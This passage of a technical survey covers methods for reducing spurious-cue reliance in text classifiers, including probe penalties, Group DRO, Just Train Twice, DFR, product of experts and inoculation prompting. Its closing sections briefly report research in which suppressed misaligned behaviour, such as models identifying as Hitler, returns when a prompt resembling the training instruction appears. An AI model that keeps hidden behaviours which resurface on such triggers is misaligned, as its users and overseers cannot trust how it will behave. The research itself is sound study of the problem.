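If a developer has some texts with known cue values, a penalty can target the cue directly. Singh proposes one based on CDRE, the cosine between a sentiment probe and a cue probe. After the first 50 training steps, the method fits both probes to a balanced pool of texts and refits them every 10 steps. It projects the last-layer representations onto the two probe directions and penalises the correlation between the projections, with τ = 0.1.

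Singh tested the penalty with 99% of training examples following the pattern. The accuracies are for test data without the pattern:

| Cue | Model | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Word overlap (MNLI) | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
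| Word overlap (MNLI) | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |

For capitals, the penalty also lowered the final CDRE from 0.28 to 0.07 in Llama and from 0.23 to 0.05 in Gemma, but robustness gaps of 20.3 and 27.3 points remained. It did not help with the speaker prefix, whose CDRE was already near zero. Singh concludes that the penalty works when the cue is entangled with sentiment, and that a low CDRE suggests mitigation may be unnecessary. However, the prefix still caused gaps of 14.0 and 11.5 points, and Just Train Twice, a reweighting method, narrowed both by about two points, so a low CDRE indicates at most that this penalty won't help.

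These results need replication before anyone relies on them. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, although they come from two models and two tasks, and both changes for the prefix are exactly −0.2. If each gain were equally likely to be any tenth of a point from 5 to 15, the chance of all four agreeing would be about one in a million. The main experiments used a single random seed. An appendix plots further seeds, and its captions describe actual runs, but the plots are titled "Illustrative seed-variation envelopes". They cover only ordinary training, so no reported result repeats the gains from the penalty.

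The comparison with ordinary training isn't quite fair either, because the penalty uses a balanced pool of texts that ordinary training doesn't. A simple alternative would be to retrain the head on that pool.

The penalty may also discourage a harmless correlation. In the two-coordinate model, the sentiment and cue directions are at right angles, but the projections onto them have a correlation of 0.4 because Spielberg's name usually appears with praise. If Singh's method computes the correlation on the biased training texts, it penalises even a network that keeps the two directions perfectly separate. The network could reduce this correlation by weakening either its sentiment signal or the cue.

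### Matching averages within each label

Deng and colleagues tested a similar penalty on images, the squared cosine between the class and cue directions. In the blond-hair task, where the cue is being male, adding the penalty to ordinary training lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.3% to 37.8%. When added to four other debiasing methods, it raised worst-group accuracy by 11.9 points for one and changed it by less than 1.5 points for the other three. These results come from a single run, but they give little support to the idea that reducing the squared cosine is enough.

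Their main penalty instead compares examples that have the same label:

penalty = (1/C) Σ_c ‖μ(c, cue) − μ(c, no cue)‖² / d

Here C is the number of classes, d is the number of entries in the representation, and μ(c, cue) is the average representation of examples in class c that have the cue. In the two-coordinate model, the difference within the positive reviews is (0, 2), which contains no sentiment, so the network can reduce it without losing any. The penalty on the angle lacks this property. In the same model, its squared cosine is 0.95 only because the name and the label are correlated.

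In the run where the angle penalty did not help ordinary training, the within-class penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 61.1%. Over three runs with a different rule for choosing the final network, accuracy rose by less, from 43.9% to 54.6%. The largest gain was 26.0 points, on photographs of cars in which both the background and a nearby object were cues.

Deng and colleagues also repeated their test of fitting a new head to the biased photographs. In this test, adding the within-class penalty to the network trained on its worst-group loss raised worst-group accuracy from 40.7% to 64.1%. The cue became less accessible but did not disappear, since a probe could still identify men with 72.2% accuracy, down from 92.5%.

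The penalty also removed information correlated with the cue. A probe for lipstick fell from 88.4% to 67.8%, while one for straight hair, which is only weakly correlated with gender in this dataset, fell only from 81.3% to 79.4%. In film reviews, a penalty on the horror genre might similarly weaken the representation of "terrifying".

Rare cues would be difficult to penalise this way, because the method estimates the averages from small batches of training examples. If 1% of reviews name Spielberg and 10% of those are negative, fewer than one in a hundred batches of 128 reviews would contain at least two negative reviews that name him. When a batch has fewer than two examples of a combination, the method uses a stored average from earlier in training, which may no longer match the network.

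### Penalising the prediction

The within-class penalty only matches averages, and groups with the same average can still differ. For example, two reviews that score −2 and 2 have the same average as two that both score 0. Veitch and colleagues' penalties for counterfactual invariance compare the whole distributions of the classifier's outputs for texts with and without the cue, either across all texts or within each label. These penalties require cue labels and knowledge of the causal direction between label and text, which determines which comparison to use. Enforcing the wrong one can increase reliance on the cue.

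Full invariance is too strict for a word that is partly a cue and partly an opinion. "Love" expresses praise in "I loved this", but not in "the girl he loves". Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent*, report that in IMDB the word goes with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label, whereas they estimate that its presence raises the probability by only 2.9%. They build on earlier work by Bansal and Sharma, which offers a penalty between the two extremes:

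penalty = (change in the prediction when the word is added − estimated effect of the word)²

If adding "love" raises a classifier's predicted probability by 0.15 and the word's estimated effect is 0.03, the penalty is (0.15 − 0.03)² = 0.0144. Setting the estimated effect to zero would penalise any change in the predicted probability when the word is added.

A word's effect is hard to estimate. "Love" tends to occur with words such as "romance", so a fair estimate has to compare reviews that are otherwise similar. One approach weights each review by one divided by the probability that a similar review would match it in containing or lacking the word. If similar reviews contain "love" 99.9% of the time, the rare one without it gets a weight of 1,000, and the estimate depends almost entirely on a few texts. Frees and Pollack therefore train a network to learn suitable weights directly. They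 checked the method by inserting "artichoke" into reviews and flipping some labels so that the word had a known effect.

Their figure for "love" is still rough. They add the word at the start of a review and remove it by masking, and neither produces natural text. A single average also assigns the same effect to "I loved this" and "the girl he loves", which the classifier should treat differently. They aimed to interpret the data, so they did not test whether penalising departures from the 2.9% makes a classifier more robust.

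### The information each method requires

| Method | What the developer supplies | When it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening | Nothing about the cue | The cue has a high variance but is not much cleaner than sentiment |
| Staying close to the pretrained model | The pretrained model | Pretraining did not already link the cue to sentiment |
| IRM | At least two environments | The cue's link to the label varies between them and that of genuine evidence does not |
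| CDRE penalty | A balanced pool with sentiment and cue labels | Overlap between the two directions causes the reliance |
| Within-class averages | Cue labels for the training texts | All combinations of label and cue are common enough |
| Counterfactual invariance | Cue labels and a causal direction | The direction is right for the dataset |
| Estimated effects | A list of words and an estimate for each | The estimates are accurate and vary little with context |

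The table leaves out the information needed to choose τ. IRM lowered accuracy on ordinary validation data in all nine of Grunenwald and colleagues' comparisons, so a developer who chose τ by that accuracy would probably set it near zero. Grunenwald and colleagues instead chose τ by accuracy on shifted data, and their values ranged from 10 for one version of the actor-name classifier to 1,000 for occupations. Choosing when to stop training raises the same issue. In one of Deng and colleagues' runs, which combined their penalty with Just Train Twice, the version with the best overall validation accuracy got every example in the worst group wrong, while a version chosen by worst-group accuracy got 73.9% of them right. Even a method that trains without cue labels may therefore need some texts in which the cue and the label disagree.

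## Changing or reweighting the training examples

The penalties discourage a classifier from using a spurious cue but leave the training reviews unchanged. A developer can instead give more weight to the exceptions (such as negative reviews that name Spielberg), remove some of the other reviews, or add new reviews in which the cue appears with the opposite label.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

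Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on MNLI, first divides the training texts into groups by label and cue value. With two labels and one name there are four groups, such as negative reviews that name Spielberg. Instead of the average loss over all texts, Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_f max_g R_g(f)

Here R_g(f) is the average loss of the classifier f in group g.

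In the two-coordinate model, this recovers the pure sentiment direction. A positive weight on the name increases the loss where the name misleads, and a negative weight increases it everywhere else, so a weight of zero minimizes the highest group loss. Accuracy is then 84% in every group.

Unlike IRM, Group DRO needs the cue value of every training text.

Group DRO can also fail when a large network memorises the exceptions, as Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary MNLI model did. Training loss is then very low in every group, so minimising the highest group loss changes little. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with a stronger L2 penalty or early stopping.

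### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no cue labels for the training texts. It assumes that a classifier that relies on a cue will make errors where the cue misleads, and uses those errors to find the exceptions. Singh ran it in three steps:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way for two passes through the data.
2. List the training sentences that it gets wrong.
3. Train again for three passes, counting each listed sentence five times.

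This fails when the cue predicts the label too well. On SST-2 with 99% of sentences following the capitals pattern, the first Llama model made only 7 errors in 10,000 training sentences, so the second round of training was almost the same as ordinary training. Accuracy on sentences without the pattern was 67.9%, compared with 69.6% for the ordinary model.

The data contained more exceptions than that. About 100 sentences were left unchanged, and roughly half of these would have been exceptions, meaning negative sentences in lower case. The first model must therefore have classified at least 43 of about 50 exceptions correctly. Yet the ordinary model probably got about 60% of such sentences wrong in the test data, if nearly all its errors there were on negative sentences. The first model had apparently memorised most of the exceptions, so step 2 did not find them. Listing errors on sentences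 held out from the first round would probably find more.

A weight of five would not have been enough even with a complete list of the exceptions, the negative sentences in lower case. Negative sentences in capitals outnumbered them by about 99 to 1. Counting seven of the 50 exceptions five times reduces this ratio to about 63 to 1, and counting all 50 five times reduces it only to about 20 to 1.

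JTT did slightly better with Singh's other cues. It raised accuracy without the speaker prefix from 86.0% to 88.1% for Llama and from 88.2% to 88.9% for Gemma. On MNLI, where the cue was word overlap, Llama's first model made 92 errors and Gemma's made 291. Gemma had more errors to reweight, but its accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.4 for Llama, possibly because many of its errors were on pairs that were simply difficult or mislabelled.

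### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) starts with a network trained in the usual way. The developer freezes every layer except the head, selects the same number of texts from each group, and fits a new head to them by logistic regression.

Suppose 1,000 reviews include 450 positive ones that name Spielberg, 50 positive ones that don't, 50 negative ones that do and 450 negative ones that don't. The smallest groups have 50 reviews, so DFR takes 50 from each group and uses only 200 of the 1,000 reviews. That is very little data for training a whole network, but DFR retrains only the head, which in a BERT classifier has fewer than a thousand weights for each label. The name doesn't predict the label in these 200 reviews, so in the two-coordinate model the new head points along (1, 0).

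Only the texts that might go into the balanced set need cue labels. In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava obtained these labels automatically by running the line of Python that defines each pattern.

If a new head greatly improves accuracy in the worst group, the representation already contained the evidence for the right label, and the old head weighted it badly. For sentiment, this would mean that a classifier can encode the reviewer's opinion well even when an actor's name changes its prediction. Unlike LEACE, DFR leaves the cue in the representation, so a probe could still detect it.

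In their August 2026 comparison on CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava found that DFR with automatic groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% but lowered overall accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. LEACE raised worst-group accuracy only to 65.4%. An earlier study reached 70.1% using DFR with identity labels supplied by people, so the automatic groups worked about as well.

Some of DFR's gain may come from balancing the labels rather than the identity mentions. Most of the comments are harmless, but DFR's groups contain about as many toxic comments as harmless ones, which makes the new head more likely to predict "toxic". This would help in the group where ordinary training did worst, toxic comments that mention Christians. When Ravuru and Srivastava instead formed groups using the ten words with the highest PMI, all of them insults, DFR still raised worst-group accuracy to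 64.8% on average, although the result varied widely between runs. Comparing DFR with a head trained on data balanced only by label would show how much of the gain depends on the cues.

### Product of experts

A product of experts trains two models together. One sees only the cue and the other reads the whole text. Training multiplies the probabilities that they give each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two labels, this is the same as adding their scores:

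combined score = score from the cue + score from the text

The training loss depends on the combined score. At test time the developer drops the cue model and uses only the text model.

Suppose 100 reviews name Spielberg, 90 of them are positive, and the cue model gives each a 90% chance of being positive. The text model starts with a score of zero for all of them. During training, each review pushes the score towards its own label, with a force equal to the probability that the combined model assigns to the wrong label. That is 0.1 for each of the 90 positive reviews and 0.9 for each of the 10 negative ones. The total is 9 in each direction, so the pushes cancel and these reviews don't train the text model to associate the name with praise. In ordinary training, every review would start with a force of 0.5, for totals of 45 towards "positive" and 5 towards "negative".

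In the two-coordinate model, the best text model is exactly (2, 0), which ignores the name. Unlike DFR, the method reaches this solution without discarding any reviews. It needs either cue values for all the training texts or a cue model too simple to learn anything but the cue.

On CivilComments, a product of experts raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 66.0%. But average accuracy over all 16 groups (eight identities, each with two labels) was 77.6%, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training, so the method had mainly shifted errors from the worst group to other groups.

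### Why the ranking reverses on MNLI

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same methods on language inference, with very different results. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs:

| Method | BERT, CivilComments | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, CivilComments | RoBERTa, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 62.1% | 55.7% | 71.3% |
| DFR | 71.8% | 37.9% | 72.1% | 70.9% |
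| All layers trained on DFR's groups | 67.0% | 68.6% | 71.8% | 74.0% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 71.3% | 64.9% | 77.0% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | 35.2% | 64.6% | 71.3% |
| Just Train Twice | not run | 62.5% | not run | 70.1% |

(They did not run JTT on CivilComments because BERT made too few errors to reweight. The worst group on MNLI has only 87 test pairs, so small differences there mean little.)

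DFR was the best of these methods on CivilComments, but it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points. The product of experts lowered it by about 1 point, and LEACE by about 15.

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the structure of the cues. On CivilComments, identity mentions occur mostly with one label, and BERT already separates toxic comments from harmless ones well, so a new head can reduce the weight on identity and keep the rest. MNLI's cues are patterns such as word overlap and negation that are spread over three labels, and a new head is too limited to correct for them.

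The results for training all the layers support this. Training on the same balanced groups that DFR used raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI to 68.6%, whereas DFR lowered it to 37.9%. The groups were therefore adequate, and the frozen representation was the obstacle. DFR works in the two-coordinate model because the first coordinate contains the sentiment. If that coordinate were 0.2y plus noise instead of y plus noise, a head that ignored the name would be right only 58% of the time.

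One part of HANS, the test set for reliance on overlap, contains pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. Ordinarily trained BERT was right on only 9.5% of these, so its representation may barely have distinguished them from true entailments. The product of experts trains every layer, so it can change the representation. It raised BERT's accuracy on these pairs to 54.3%, though single runs ranged from 37% to 75%. RoBERTa started at 80.5%, and DFR left its worst-group accuracy on MNLI almost unchanged.

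Another check, apparently also on MNLI, measured how much BERT's predictions changed when an edit removed a cue. DFR reduced these changes by 62% and the product of experts by 52%. DFR thus seems to have reduced reliance on the cues at least as much, but without better evidence to put in their place. (Less confident predictions would also make the changes smaller.)

LEACE probably failed on MNLI for a related reason. Erasing a cue that correlates with a label also removes some of the evidence for the label, and overlap is partly legitimate evidence.

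An actor's name in a review is probably more like an identity mention in CivilComments than like word overlap in MNLI, because pretrained models encode sentiment well and a name is easy to separate from it. Klein's probes support this. They were in effect new heads on frozen representations, and training them on balanced reviews was enough to make them nearly ignore first-person wording. Ravuru and Srivastava's null result on sentiment doesn't resolve the question, because it concerned only sentiment words.

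### Training on edited reviews

Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers edit reviews to reverse their sentiment, and the edited reviews can also serve as training data. Classifiers trained on both original and edited reviews did nearly as well on each kind as classifiers trained only on that kind.

Later results on data from other sources were mixed. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2022) found that training on counterfactual pairs can stop a model from learning genuine evidence that the editors did not change.

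For example, suppose a review contains two independent signs of the writer's opinion: the adjectives and whether the writer stayed to the end of the film. Each is as noisy as the sentiment coordinate in the two-coordinate model. A classifier that uses one of them is right on 84% of ordinary reviews, and one that uses both equally is right on 92%. If editors change only the adjectives, staying to the end is equally common with both labels in the combined data, just like the director's name. A classifier trained on this data uses neither the director's name nor whether the writer stayed, and is right on 84% of ordinary reviews.

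Joshi and He therefore call for more varied edits. A single editor is unlikely to provide them, because two workers who revised the same IMDB review mostly changed different words.

Edits that change the cue and keep the opinion avoid this problem, because all the genuine evidence still matches the label. If a developer adds a copy of every review with Spielberg's name inserted or removed, the name becomes equally common in positive and negative reviews. But this helps only with cues the developer has identified.

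Language models have made it cheap to edit training examples, whether the edit changes the label or keeps it. Ravuru and Srivastava describe a 2025 method by Jaimes, tested on the language-inference dataset SNLI, which finds two-word phrases that predict a label too well and has a language model rewrite the first sentence so that the label changes. UNMASK instead removes the cue and keeps the label. Its edits for MNLI cost about $7 to generate. In the human check, the label was still right for 49 of 50 edited comments from CivilComments but only 45 of 50 edited MNLI pairs, so some edits would train a model on the wrong label.

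Ravuru and Srivastava used these edits only for testing, not training, partly because edited text can have regularities of its own. BERT could often distinguish Kaushik and colleagues' revisions from the originals, and a language model's edits might be just as recognisable. If a larger share of one label's examples are edited, the traces of editing become a new spurious cue.

### Naming the cue in the training prompt

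When the classifier is a language model that follows a prompt, another option is to change the instructions and leave the reviews and labels alone. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes that instruction at test time.

One of their experiments used restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4. They selected training reviews so that those mentioning the ambiance always scored 3 or 4, while all others scored 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt listed the topics the review mentioned, which made the cue easy to find. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to output the score. In the test reviews, they reversed the link between ambiance and score, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

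They tried six inoculation prompts, each describing the link between ambiance and sentiment in some form, and averaged the results over at least ten training runs. One prompt read, "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the biased data. The worst still did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a test-time reminder that any review can have any score. Prompts that named the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and testing does not by itself explain the gains.

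Wichers and colleagues explain the effect by what remains to be learned. If the instruction already makes the model give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance, training has little reason to build in that habit. They express this as

change without the instruction = k × (level in the training data − level the instruction produces before training)

where k measures how well learning with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. Suppose that the training data reward adding 2 points for ambiance, and that the instruction alone makes the untrained model add 1.5. Training then needs to teach only the remaining 0.5. If k is 1, and the original model added nothing without the instruction, the trained model adds 0.5 points at test time instead of 2.

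The formula implies that stronger instructions should protect better. In the restaurant experiment, how strongly a prompt produced the bias before training had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the model did after training with that prompt. A developer can therefore compare prompts without training a model for each one. The method doesn't need cue labels on individual reviews, but the developer has to know the cue well enough to describe it, and the model has to understand the description, so the method isn't suited to a BERT classifier that was never trained to follow instructions.

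Training a model to give consistent answers, for example across different samples or prompt formats, is much less effective against this cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, also made models associate ambiance with high scores, then tried seven such methods. Overall, the methods had almost no systematic effect on how much the models relied on the cue. This is unsurprising, since a model that follows the cue every time is already consistent.

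Inoculation can even separate two properties that always occur together in training, which reweighting the examples cannot do. In a concurrent paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

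Separating two properties is harder when they are related. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both empathetic and playful, and used inoculation (asking for playful responses) to try to prevent it from learning the playfulness. This worked, but it also kept the model from learning empathy, because the request for playfulness had already made its responses more empathetic.

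Using the same instruction throughout training can also make everything the model learns depend on that instruction, including the intended task. The post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that varying the instruction's wording reduces this effect. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) recommends giving the instruction only with examples that may show the unwanted behaviour. In six experiments, using an ordinary prompt for examples known to be clean preserved more of the desired behaviour on average and left less of the unwanted behaviour.

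Inoculation suppresses a behaviour without erasing it. When the test prompt included an instruction to rely on ambiance, the inoculated restaurant model did so more than an ordinarily trained model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a more extreme case outside sentiment, with fine-tuning data that could lead models to identify as Hitler. After inoculation, none did so without a system prompt, but 90% did when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt. Close paraphrases of that prompt also brought the behaviour back.

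A prompt can have this effect even if its wording differs from the original instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. Prompts brought a behaviour back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning, but the experiments did not show that it caused the return. Testing a sentiment classifier with a few neutral prompts could therefore miss a cue that returns when a user asks about the restaurant's atmosphere.
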